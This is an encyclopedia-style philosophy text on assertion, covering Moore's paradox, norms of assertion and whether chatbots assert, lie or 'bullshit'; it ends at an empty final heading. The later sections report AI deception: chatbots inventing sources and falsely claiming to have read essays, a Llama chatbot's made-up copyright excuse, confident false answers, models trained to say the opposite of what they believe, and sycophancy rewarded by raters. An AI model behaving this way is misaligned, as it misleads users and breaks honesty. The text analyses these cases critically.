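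A two-year-old who says that the dog has gone may want her mother to believe it, but she probably doesn't intend her mother to recognize that she wants this, so she doesn't meet Grice's conditions. She doesn't meet Bach and Harnish's definition either, which requires her to intend her words as a reason for her mother to think that she believes the dog has gone. Williams could count her words as a direct expression of belief. If the dog is only behind the sofa, her mother will correct her but won't expect her to give reasons. Perhaps she is learning to assert and already does part of what adults do.

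Stella may meet one intention-based definition of assertion without meeting another. She wants her pupils to believe in evolution, and to believe it partly because she tells them about it, so she meets Grice's conditions. Bach and Harnish require a speaker to intend her words as a reason to think that she believes what she says. Stella doesn't intend this if she would be happy for her pupils to know that she is a creationist.

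### Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore noticed that it would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence isn't a contradiction, because it would be true of Ana if she were in a windowless room and didn't believe that it was raining when it was. Ben can say that it is raining but Ana doesn't believe it, and she can say the next day that it was raining but she didn't believe it. She can even suppose it now, as in "If it is raining but I don't believe that it is, I'll get wet." The absurdity arises only when she asserts it of herself in the present tense.

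Moore explained this by saying that a speaker implies that she believes what she asserts. Ana first implies that she believes it is raining, and then says that she doesn't. Bach and Harnish can explain it similarly, since she would be offering her words as a reason to think she has a belief while denying that she has it.

With the knowledge norm, the explanation takes four steps:

1. To follow the norm, Ana must know that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it is.
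2. If she knows that it is raining, she believes that it is.
3. If she knows that she doesn't believe it, then she doesn't, because people can know only what is true.
4. She would have to both believe and not believe that it is raining, so she can't follow the norm.

Williamson adds that "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds just as odd, and a similar argument shows that nobody can know this about herself. Tebben can't use the argument about the original sentence, because step 2 assumes that knowledge requires belief.

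The belief norm also explains the original sentence. If Ana believes all of it, she believes that it is raining, which makes the second half false. So she must either break the norm or say something false. But the belief norm doesn't explain Williamson's version, since someone can believe that it is raining and also believe that she doesn't know it.

Both versions are a problem for Lackey's norm. It is reasonable for Stella to believe that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and reasonable for her to believe that she doesn't believe it. So under the norm alone, she could tell the class, "Humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but I don't believe that they did." Lackey accepts this and adds a rule against misleading people. Willard-Kyle needs no extra rule, because even if a speaker is in a position to know each half of such a sentence, she can't be in a position to know the whole, which is impossible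 for her to know.

The other two accounts need an added claim about belief to explain why Ana sounds absurd. In Stalnaker's model, Ben could accept her sentence and keep only the worlds in which it is raining and she doesn't believe it. On a commitment account, Ana might be able to meet her responsibilities by citing a weather report for the rain and her own state of mind for her lack of belief. Peirce did add such a claim, because he thought that asserting also gives the hearer evidence of what the speaker believes.

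The paradox therefore supports some connection between assertion and belief or knowledge, but it doesn't show that the connection is a norm. Peter Unger held that speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view explains the same oddities without a special rule for assertion.

### In what sense assertion aims at truth

Many philosophers say that assertion aims at truth, including Dummett, who compared truth in assertion with winning at chess. Marsili explains this aim as a condition for the act to succeed. When Ana says that the museum is open, her assertion is correct only if the museum is open, whatever she hopes to achieve by it. By contrast, if Ana orders the staff to open the museum and they don't, they have disobeyed her, but her order wasn't incorrect.

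Deflationists can accept this, just as they accept that assertion has a standard beyond justification. Williams made the stronger claim that only talk about facts aims at truth. On one version of his view, "It is wrong to steal" is an assertion only if there are moral facts.

An assertion can also fail to achieve its aim without breaking a norm. The man whose cat had just been stolen had excellent grounds for saying that he had a cat at home, so he met the justification norm, but what he said was false. Similarly, a doctor can treat a patient properly and fail to cure her. Distinguishing aims from norms helps defenders of the justification norm, who otherwise find it hard to say what is wrong with a false assertion made for good reason.

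Aiming at truth doesn't distinguish assertions from guesses. If Ben guesses that the museum is open and it is shut, he has guessed wrong. But if Ana asks him how he knows, he can say that he doesn't, which would normally be improper if he had asserted that the museum was open.

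## Whether a language model can assert

If a user asks a chatbot how it knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain, it might cite the Spanish constitution or link to an official page. It doesn't usually reply that it was only guessing. In this respect its claim about Madrid looks more like an assertion than a guess. Whether it is one matters because people can hold a speaker to what she asserts. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model's words could refer to the right things while its statements were still false or unstable. He therefore turns from reference to assertion, commitment and accountability.

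### Why a chatbot's answers look like assertions

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) collects the main reasons for thinking that chatbots assert. One is that people keep using chatbots partly because the answers are informative often enough. Being informative therefore seems to be part of a chatbot's function, which fits the view that assertion aims at truth.

Chatbots also seem to use sentences in different ways. A chatbot can output "Seville is the capital of Spain" as the answer to a question or as a line in a short story. People complain that it "hallucinated" only when it was answering a question. They seem to assume that the chatbot presented the sentence as a fact in the answer but not in the story.

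Unlike a clock or a recorded message, a chatbot can also give reasons for an answer when a user challenges it, and withdraw the answer if she shows that it is wrong. Users treat chatbots much as they treat human speakers. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, imagines a user who thanks a digital assistant for telling him that a film starts at eight. He later complains that the time was wrong, and the assistant apologizes. Löhr thinks people have only the vocabulary of human speech to describe such an exchange.

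Williams and Bayne accept that none of this proves that chatbots assert. A chatbot may also apologize for a correct answer if the user objects to it. And people say that a clock "says" it is half past four without thinking that the clock has told them anything.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suspect that philosophers have modeled theories of assertion too closely on human beings, and they expect that a more abstract theory would cover machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would first have to develop this theory and show that it was better than the existing ones, and that Cappelen and Dever do neither. A theory designed to include chatbots would also need a principled way to avoid implying that clocks make assertions.

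### Having something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that anything that can assert must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it.

A base model doesn't meet the first requirement, because its outputs are only supposed to be probable continuations of a text. Butlin and Viebahn allow that a model may meet it after developers train it for correctness. Their argument is similar to Coelho Mollo and Millière's about the content of internal states, and it has the same weakness, because it is unclear that the outputs are supposed to be true if raters reward agreement with the user.

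Butlin and Viebahn think that no current chatbot meets the second requirement. They regard assertion as a social practice with norms, and hold that these norms apply only to those whom others can sanction for breaking them. As Williams and Bayne explain, sanctioning a speaker in this sense has three conditions:

- Other people keep track of how credible she is.
- She is sensitive to the fact that they do.
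- Losing credibility is bad for her.

Users do learn which chatbots to trust, and raters' judgments of credibility shape a model during training, so some chatbots may meet the first two conditions. Butlin and Viebahn use the example of a thermometer to show that these conditions aren't enough. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its users' loss of trust, but it doesn't seem to assert anything, and nobody has punished it. They think the thermometer has no interests, and that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have them.

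One possible reply is that companies make assertions although they aren't conscious. A railway that announces the wrong departure time has said something false. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that the railway's managers care about its reputation. That seems right, but then the interests behind an assertion can belong to someone other than whatever produced the words. A company that develops a chatbot also loses customers if the chatbot's answers are unreliable. This suggests that the company might be an asserter, though it doesn't make the chatbot one.

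Developers already respond to false answers in ways that look a little like sanctions. They can retrain the model to make it less likely to repeat them. But recalibrating a thermometer also makes false readings less likely, and neither system is obviously worse off afterwards. Memory between conversations makes a chatbot more like a human speaker. If it stores a note that a user no longer trusts the opening hours it gives her, her distrust can change how it answers her next week. The chatbot is then sensitive to its credibility with that user, but this doesn't make low credibility bad for it.

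Withdrawing a model from use looks most like punishment, but it would harm the model, and so punish it, only if being in use were good for it. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the company's loss was much easier to identify than any loss to the model.

Suppose a future model reliably avoided careless statements because they might lead its developers to withdraw it, and did so even in situations unlike any in its training. It would be harder to say that the model had nothing to lose. This might amount to caring about its credibility, or the model might be a more complicated version of the thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn give no theory of interests that would decide which.

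### Intentions and agency

Reto Gubelmann argues that language models can't perform speech acts, at least for now, because they aren't agents. According to Williams and Bayne, he denies that they can form the necessary intentions and points out that they have no interests of their own. In 1973, Bernard Williams raised a similar objection to describing machines as making assertions. He thought that our concept of assertion was tied to deciding whether to say what one believes.

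Williams and Bayne cite work by Todd and colleagues, who found activations that seem to encode a task, such as naming the capital of a country. By adding or removing these "function vectors", they could start or interrupt the task across many kinds of text. An intention guides action in a similar way. Cooney's models, which developers had trained to say the opposite of what they believed, also suggest that a model's outputs can differ systematically from its internal estimate of the truth. So a model may have something like the gap between belief and speech that Bernard Williams thought a machine lacked.

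But a state that makes a model name capitals need not be the model's own purpose. The researchers chose the task in these experiments, just as training caused Cooney's models to depart from the truth. Human purposes also have causes, and a clerk may name capitals only because her employer pays her to. Unlike the model, though, she has other aims that this one serves, such as keeping her job. Gubelmann's point about interests is therefore more persuasive than a flat denial that models have intentions, and it is nearly equivalent to Butlin and Viebahn's third condition.

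### From causes to other minds

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, takes no position on whether models have intentions. He argues that they can't have intentions about other people's mental states:

1. Language models can't learn or understand causal relations.
2. Understanding beliefs and intentions requires a theory of mind, which is a theory of what mental states cause and what causes them.
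3. Asserting requires an intention about a hearer's beliefs.
4. So language models can't assert.

For the first premise, Tiehen relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that statistics alone can't establish what causes what. Tiehen's example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, for 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had held prayers for rain in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and that rain tended to follow droughts.

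To see the difference, suppose that half of all weeks follow a drought. It rains in 60% of those weeks and in 20% of the others, and the church prays only after a drought. Pearl distinguishes the chance of rain when people observe a prayer from the chance when someone intervenes to make a prayer happen, for example by tossing a coin each week to decide:

- P(rain | prayer) = 0.6
- P(rain | do(prayer)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

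It rains in 40% of all weeks, so the intervention makes no difference. But someone with only the records of prayer and rain could equally well conclude that prayer works. Pearl thinks a learner needs some causal assumptions to begin with, and that standard neural networks have none.

Tiehen mostly takes Pearl's view for granted, but acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic about language models. There are good reasons to doubt that Pearl's view applies to chatbots. Besides data like the table of prayers and rainfall, a model's training text contains the economists' explanation and reports of many experiments. People learn most of what they know about causes from such testimony. Tiehen could reply that a model learns only which words occur with "causes", but that depends on the disputed question of whether training on text gives internal states any content, which Pearl's argument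 doesn't address. Developers also train models to write and run code. During this training, the models get feedback on the effects of their own outputs, which is more like running an experiment than reading records.

The second premise depends on a theory of how people understand one another. Tiehen mentions the main alternative, on which people use their own minds to simulate other people's, but sets it aside. He then has to explain why models do well on tests of theory of mind. In one test of GPT-4, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 correctly predicted that she would look in the original folder. Another study used questions with six levels of nested mental states ("I know that you believe that I want…"). GPT-4 answered 93% of them correctly, and human adults answered 82%.

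Tiehen replies that a model could succeed by learning how words such as "belief" and "desire" are used together, without understanding the states they stand for. This is possible, and Tomer Ullman found that small changes to such tests led GPT-3.5 to give wrong answers. But a right answer about Alice is some evidence that a model represents what she believes. Tiehen gives it little weight mainly because he has already concluded that models can't understand causes, so his reply is no stronger than that conclusion.

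He acknowledges the limits of the third premise. Some philosophers think that a speaker asserts something by expressing a belief, whether or not she has any intentions about the hearer. If a speaker can express a belief without having the concept of belief, a model without a theory of mind could still assert.

### Closing the tab

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, bases his argument on what people owe one another in conversation. He says a speaker has discursive respect for someone if she is disposed to take that person's conversational goal into account and to speak accordingly. For example, a woman who offers to help a stranger at a station should find out where he wants to go, and shouldn't walk off while he is explaining. His argument is roughly this:

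1. Cooperative speakers must have discursive respect.
2. Current language models can't have it, so they can't be cooperative speakers.
3. Asserting requires the ability to transmit knowledge in the way people do when an assertion goes well.
4. Only something that can be a cooperative speaker has this ability.
5. So current language models can't assert.

Almotahari defends the second premise indirectly. If two people are cooperating and one respects the other's goals, the other ought to return that respect. Not returning it would be taking advantage of the first person. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still generating text owes the chatbot nothing. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for the user, because otherwise the user would have had to return it.

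Most people would probably agree that closing the tab isn't unfair to the chatbot, but there is another explanation for this. Taking advantage of a friend is wrong partly because she loses something. If a chatbot has nothing to lose, closing the tab isn't unfair to it, even if it is reliably disposed to take the user's goal into account. Almotahari himself suggests that we owe chatbots no respect because disrespect can't harm them, for instance by making them feel small. That explains why the user owes the chatbot nothing, but it doesn't show that the chatbot lacks the disposition. He could reply that a disposition isn't really respect if it places no obligation on others. But then the first premise needs more support, because it isn't obvious why only something that can be hurt could be a cooperative speaker.

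As more direct evidence, he also notes that models often make false statements because their training rewards plausible text. This applies mainly to base models. How well later training corrects the problem is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by subject and chatbot.

The third and fourth premises limit what the argument can show. Almotahari uses "assertion" for one particular way of transmitting knowledge. He accepts that very young children don't assert in this sense, though they can tell people things in some other way. Anyone who uses the word more broadly could accept his whole argument and still say that chatbots assert. He would answer that his narrower use picks out a real kind of communication, just as "gold" picks out an element and not everything jewelers call gold.

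### Speaking for someone else

If chatbots don't assert, their output might still be a proxy assertion, made through them by a developer or user. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to the speech of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for the request.

This is clearly right in some cases. If a woman has a chatbot draft a letter to her landlord, reads the draft and sends it, she has asserted its contents. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a police department that issues traffic fines through an AI system and takes responsibility for whatever it outputs. An airline that uses a chatbot to tell customers its refund rules is in a similar position.

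It is harder to find anyone who asserts the sentence about Madrid. The user can't be asserting it, because she asked the question to find out the answer. Nobody at the company that developed the chatbot chose the sentence or knows that she received it. The company may also warn users that the chatbot can make mistakes, which suggests that the company doesn't endorse every output. Williams and Bayne note that a recorded announcement is different, because a person has chosen its words.

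Butlin and Viebahn raise another difficulty, which Williams and Bayne report. Some proxies only read out a script, and the person who wrote or approved it makes the assertion. Others decide how to put their employer's position, and they make their own assertions about what the employer thinks. A chatbot does much more than read a script. If it resembles the second kind of proxy, it must itself meet the requirements for assertion, so calling it a proxy doesn't avoid the question of whether it can assert.

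The problem becomes practical when a chatbot gives a false answer. Philosophers already discuss "responsibility gaps", in which a machine causes harm but nobody controlled or could have predicted what it did. Andreas Matthias's example is an elevator that learns from a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. One could dismiss this as an accident, but Löhr thinks that is harder to do with a chatbot's false statement, because assertions create obligations to particular people. If a friend tells you that the bank is open on Sundays and it isn't, she owes you an apology or an excuse that she doesn't owe to anyone else. If a chatbot tells you the same thing, something seems to owe you an apology, but the chatbot doesn't seem capable of owing anything.

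Löhr argues that a proxy can't fill this gap, and that people can make sense of their conversations with chatbots only by treating the chatbots themselves as responsible. He prefers to broaden our notion of responsibility to include them. The other option he sees is to say that chatbots don't really speak, which would leave us with no good way to describe what they do.

The first option has smaller drawbacks than he suggests. People say that a map "shows" a road or that a clock "says" it is noon without blaming the map or the clock, and they could learn to talk about chatbots in a similar way. Broadening responsibility would also do little to help the person who went to the bank on a Sunday. A chatbot can output an apology and a promise to be more careful, but it can't act on the promise later if it has no memory of the conversation, and it has nothing to compensate her with.

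The company can compensate her even if it didn't assert anything. So in practice, the two responsibilities in Marsili's definition of assertion can fall to different parties. The chatbot gives reasons for the claim when the user asks, but only the company can bear the cost if the claim is false. People disagree about what to call the chatbot's answer partly because a human speaker normally has both responsibilities.

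### Make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) proposes that people only pretend that chatbots make assertions. He starts from the view that a chatbot's outputs are meaningless, since it has no communicative intentions and doesn't follow linguistic conventions. But people do learn from chatbots, as when someone asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and it answers "Ouagadougou".

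Mallory explains this with Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In a play, a banana can serve as Brutus's dagger, whatever its grower intended. Sometimes people use a pretence to learn about the real world. If a friend says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you find out where Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot. On Mallory's view, a user similarly learns the capital of Spain by imagining that the chatbot is a person telling her what it is.

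Mallory uses the same idea to defend the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. She had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum feared that programs like his could make normal people delusional. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was absorbed in a game of make-believe, as people can be moved by a film without believing it.

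This is a sensible account of ELIZA, but like Hattiangadi and Schoubye's appeal to pretence, it doesn't explain why a chatbot's answers are so often right. Imagining Italy as a boot helps people find Crotone because the coast really has that shape, whereas the user's imagination doesn't make a chatbot reliable. Mallory compares chatbots with scientific instruments, which also give people knowledge without asserting anything. The comparison is good, but it doesn't depend on the user pretending.

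Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism makes a chatbot too much like a calculator. Mallory sees no deep difference in their capacity for speech acts and thinks a chatbot is just a more effective prop. But a chatbot can defend an answer and take it back, and may have internal states that track whether the answer is true. Fictionalism also has trouble explaining complaints, because a user who misses a train after a false answer isn't pretending when she asks the company for her money back, even if she may be pretending when she scolds the chatbot.

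A fictionalist could agree with Stone and Stojnić that the Madrid sentence has its ordinary English meaning and still hold that users only pretend that the chatbot asserts it. This version of fictionalism avoids the objections to treating the sentence as meaningless, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot's answers are reliable.

### Toddlers and proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who says "Zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo. But she may only partly understand the word, have little idea what her listener believes, and not care about her credibility. When a child can take only a few unsteady steps, it is pointless to argue about whether she can walk. Williams and Bayne think the toddler is at a similar stage with assertion. They call her a proto-asserter, and say that chatbots are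 proto-asserters too.

Williams and Bayne then reinterpret the objections to chatbot assertion as evidence that chatbots only partly have some of the relevant abilities. A blind person can partly understand "red" from how other people use the word, and a model trained on text might too. Models have internal states that meet some of the standards for belief, and their ability to reason about other minds is at best unreliable. Models also meet two of Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions for sanction. The self-calibrating thermometer meets the same two, but Williams and Bayne don't have to count it as a proto-asserter, because it can't defend its readings or switch from reporting the temperature to telling a story.

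Green and Michel deny that a speech act can be partial. They think a person has either promised or not, and that the same goes for asserting. This is plausible for a single act by a competent adult. But people acquire the ability to promise gradually, and Williams and Bayne need only this claim about abilities.

A more serious worry is that toddlers and chatbots have almost opposite strengths. A toddler wants things, cares about her listener and has seen the elephants, but she can't defend what she says. A chatbot can produce a fluent defense of nearly anything, but it's doubtful that it wants or cares about anything. Williams and Bayne accept that the profiles differ. But if assertion depends mainly on having something at stake, the toddler is close to asserting and the chatbot may not be, and calling them both proto-asserters hides this difference. The label also leaves open who must answer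 for a false statement. Adults don't hold a toddler to what she says, but they expect her to grow out of this stage, and there is no guarantee that a chatbot will.

### Moore's paradox as a test

It might seem that researchers could settle some of this by testing whether models understand the rules of assertion. Zheng and colleagues did so with Moore's paradox. They took 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and turned each into three sentences spoken by someone called Robin:

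- Coherent: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- Moorean: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- Contradictory: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

They asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from the Qwen 3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families whether what Robin said made sense. They ran each model with and without reasoning before the answer. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often. People rank them in the same order, and only Haiku with reasoning departed from that order. Rewording the Moorean sentences didn't make any family of models accept them more often, so the models weren't just recognizing a familiar string of words.

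Zheng and colleagues then kept the sentence the same and changed what Robin was doing. In the new version, a teacher asks each student to read aloud the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads out "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it. This isn't absurd, because she was only reading. The models' acceptance changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
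|---|---|---|
| Moorean, with the first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, but not from the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting alone had a much smaller effect, so most of the models were responding to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it out.

The next experiment tested whether they reached these judgments by thinking about the speaker. A listener who does this can use the following rule:

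P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

If Robin would never say the sentence in a situation, the last term is zero, and a listener who hears it should rule out that situation. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and had each model rate how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each. In separate prompts, they gave the model a sentence and asked how likely each situation was.

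In one situation, Robin has good evidence for something she believes is false. For example, she has read the inspection reports for a glass skywalk but still believes it isn't safe. Under the justification norm, speakers should assert what their evidence supports, so she may say it is safe. Under the belief norm, they should assert what they believe, so she may say it isn't. Nearly all the models predicted she would say it wasn't safe. Across the 12 situations, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models fitted the belief norm better than the justification norm, while the K2 models with reasoning fitted both equally well.

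Most of the models that followed the belief norm also predicted that Robin would never say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that" in this situation. But when told that she had said it, they treated this as a situation she might well be in. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. Without it, each family of models wrongly allowed 2% to 34% of the situations it should have excluded, and with it, 27% to 58%. The Qwen models and Haiku also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues therefore think the models recalled a rule about Moorean sentences rather than working out from Robin's state of mind what was wrong.

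The evidence for this has limits. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and they didn't test the largest closed models. Showing that human listeners are more consistent would also take a matching experiment with people. And when the "speaker" follows the belief norm, the model is predicting that Robin will follow it, which doesn't show whether the model follows the norm in its own answers.

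Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the norms of assertion apply to a model. Whether a person owes tax in Spain depends on whether she is a resident or a tourist, regardless of how well she knows Spanish tax law. Some philosophers think that a speaker has to understand the norms of assertion before they apply to her, and for them the reading-aloud result is modest evidence in the models' favor. But if Butlin and Viebahn are right, the norms wouldn't apply to a model that had nothing to lose, even if it understood them completely.

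### "Madrid is the capital of Spain"

Marsili's *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* considers several conceptions of assertion instead of choosing one. He argues that a machine's outputs satisfy them to different degrees, which explains why people feel that chatbots assert in one sense and not in another. But someone who wants to know whether she can hold a chatbot to what it says still has to decide which conception matters for that purpose, presumably the one based on commitment.

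Suppose a user of a general-purpose chatbot asks for the capital of Spain and receives the usual answer. The accounts give these verdicts:

| Account | Has the chatbot asserted that Madrid is the capital? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative intention | Not on present evidence | Whether it intends to affect what the user believes by having her recognize this intention |
| Direct expression of belief | Perhaps | Whether a state that deserves to be called a belief causes the answer |
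| Common ground | It has done what an assertion does to a conversation, but so would a supposition | Whether the user accepts the answer and both sides then build on it |
| Norm, with sanctions | No | Whether losing credibility is bad for it |
| Norm, without sanctions | Perhaps | Whether understanding the rule, or being open to criticism, is enough to bring it under the rule |
| Almotahari's cooperative speech | No, if his second premise is true | Whether it can have discursive respect |
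| Commitment | Not fully | Whether it can answer for a falsehood as well as give reasons |

None of these verdicts depends on whether the sentence is true. They would be the same if the chatbot had answered "Seville". But who deploys the chatbot can matter a great deal. If Spain's tourist board used the same model to answer visitors' questions on its website and took responsibility for its answers, then on the norm and commitment accounts the board would be asserting that Madrid is the capital, whatever was happening inside the model.

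## Lying, bullshit and aiming at the truth

When a chatbot gives a false answer, people may say that it lied, made a mistake, hallucinated or bullshitted. Each description implies something different about what was going on inside it. *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, describes an exchange from November 2024 in which a user asked a chatbot built on Llama 3.1 for links to its sources. The chatbot said it couldn't give any and, when asked why, said that links might infringe copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that this made no sense, the chatbot said that its training data contained no web addresses, that it didn't know the reasons for the policy, and that it shouldn't have made the claim about copyright.

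On the usual definition, a person lies if she states something she believes to be false and intends her hearer to believe it. The statement may turn out to be true, as when a man who thinks Barcelona is the capital of Spain tells a tourist that it is Madrid. Someone who says something false but believes it is making an honest error, not lying.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. In an example from Fisher (2024), a politician visiting a town says that its people make it the wonderful place it is, without knowing or caring whether this is true. He needs no belief about the town, but Frankfurt thought that he must still be hiding something. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's claim that what the bullshitter "does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise". The politician wants people to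 think that he is telling them what he has found out about the town.

The Llama chatbot lied about copyright only if it believed its explanation was false and intended the user to accept it. It made an honest error only if it believed the explanation. If it had no beliefs about why it couldn't give links, it did neither, and bullshit is the obvious remaining possibility. Its second explanation may have had no better basis than its first.

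### Hard and soft bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT bullshits, and that people should stop calling its false answers hallucinations. Someone who hallucinates seems to perceive something that isn't there, but a chatbot that invents a court case hasn't perceived anything. A chatbot also produces true and false answers by the same process, so a false answer isn't a sign that the process has broken down.

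They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what he is doing, as the politician does, and soft bullshit if he doesn't. Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit runs as follows:

1. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to say what is true.
2. If it does have intentions, they reflect what its developers designed it to do, which is to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. So it still doesn't intend to say what is true.
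3. Either way, it is indifferent to the truth of what it says.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" accepts that ChatGPT will often be right, since people write more truths than chance would produce. A human bullshitter can often be right too. So on the paper's view, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is soft bullshit when ChatGPT outputs it, even though it is true.

They are less sure about hard bullshit, because it requires something like an intention to mislead. They suggest that training resembles artificial selection, and that a function acquired this way might count as an intention. ChatGPT's function would be to pass for a speaker with beliefs and purposes. Its conversation with Amanda Guinzburg fits this description well. When it told her it was reading every word of essays it had never retrieved, it misrepresented both what it was doing and what the essays contained. But a chatbot that says it is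 a program and can't open the links doesn't misrepresent itself, so chatbots produce hard bullshit only sometimes, if at all.

The three philosophers defended their view again in *ChatGPT is Still Bullshit*, a paper for the 2025 Conference on Philosophy of AI. The main criticisms, according to their abstract, are that "bullshit" may be only a metaphor, and one that treats a program too much like a person. Critics also say that the term may not be faithful to Frankfurt, that it may mislead people about how useful chatbots are, and that another word may be better. The philosophers think these criticisms deserve answers but that none is decisive.

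### Whether a machine can be indifferent

One objection is that rocks don't care about the truth either, but they aren't bullshitters. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and appears to perform speech acts. Their reply explains why the question arises for chatbots, but not why having no attitude to the truth should count as being indifferent to it. Wyatt, in *Output first*, reports an objection by Gunkel and Coghlan that human bullshitters could care whether they are right, while it is highly contentious whether a language model could. We criticize the politician partly because he could have taken an interest in the town. If a model can't care about anything, calling it indifferent suggests a failing it can't have.

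Fisher also argues that if models lack the intentions that saying something requires, they can't be indifferent to what they say, because they don't say anything. In the same way, wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore defines bullshit for machines without referring to speech or attitudes. On her definition, a model bullshits if it responds to a request for facts with a proposition it hasn't first checked for truth. It doesn't bullshit when it writes a story on request, since the user isn't asking for facts.

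On this definition, whether a chatbot bullshits depends on how it produces a particular answer. Fisher asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In October 2023 it described how he lost his footing, fell in and came out smiling. In November, given the same prompt, it said there was no record of such an incident. Fisher thought it seemed to have begun checking its answers. One prompt is weak evidence of that, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but she is right that safeguards could determine whether a chatbot bullshits.

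Her definition needs an account of what counts as assessing a proposition. A tourist office clerk who tells visitors that Madrid is the capital of Spain without considering whether it is true isn't bullshitting. Presumably this is because she learned it from reliable people and would notice if it stopped being true. If the clerk's earlier learning can count as assessment, then a model's training might count too, at least where that training selected for accuracy.

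Wyatt avoids these questions by looking only at the output. On his definition, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. If a philosopher asks a chatbot for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth and it invents all five, its answer is bullshit, but another chatbot's report of real flaws in the philosopher's draft isn't. Wyatt can therefore say, as seems natural, that chatbots bullshit only some of the time, whereas Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to count the useful report as bullshit too. But his definition also counts honest errors as bullshit. If Ana reads an outdated notice and sincerely tells Ben the wrong closing time for the museum, she doesn't help him at all, yet she wasn't bullshitting. Frankfurt introduced the notion to separate people like Ana from people like the politician, and a definition based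 only on outputs can't do that.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, conclude that chatbots don't hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong model for their mistakes. In another abstract for the 2025 conference, Merel Semeijn applies Frankfurt's idea to users instead. She suggests that many people act as if chatbots produce meaningful utterances, without knowing or caring whether they do. Indifference is easier to attribute to these users than to a chatbot, because the users are capable of caring.

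### Training for accuracy and training for approval

The other main objection is that developers design chatbots partly to be accurate. Gunkel and Coghlan point out that models with further training for correctness appear to track the truth. If so, it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe a system designed to sound human, which fits a base model much better than a chatbot whose developers rewarded correct answers. They could reply that the chatbot still has no intention to be accurate. But they can't then use its design to decide what it would intend if it had intentions, because it is now designed partly for accuracy.

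In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that further training on raters' preferences makes the problem worse, because raters tend to prefer complete, polished and confident answers and mark down those that admit uncertainty. A model trained this way learns to sound as if it knows. In one of DeVilling's examples, from October 2024, a user asks a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and the model answers 3:47 p.m. When the user points out that it has no access to the current time, the model apologizes and agrees that it shouldn't have given one.

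DeVilling calls this "structural indifference", meaning that the reward doesn't depend on truth, whatever the model's state of mind. This avoids the objection that a machine can't be indifferent, because the indifference lies in how people train it. But DeVilling goes too far in claiming that in such training "truth carries no gradient", that is, never pushes the model either way. On most prompts, the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored correcting a user's mistake above agreeing with it. So truth does affect the reward, but it competes with other things that raters like. DeVilling also relies on sample conversations and other people's studies, and doesn't test whether training on approval causes the confident inventions. And "liar" is the wrong word, since DeVilling accepts Frankfurt's point that liars have to keep track of the truth.

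### The reward for guessing

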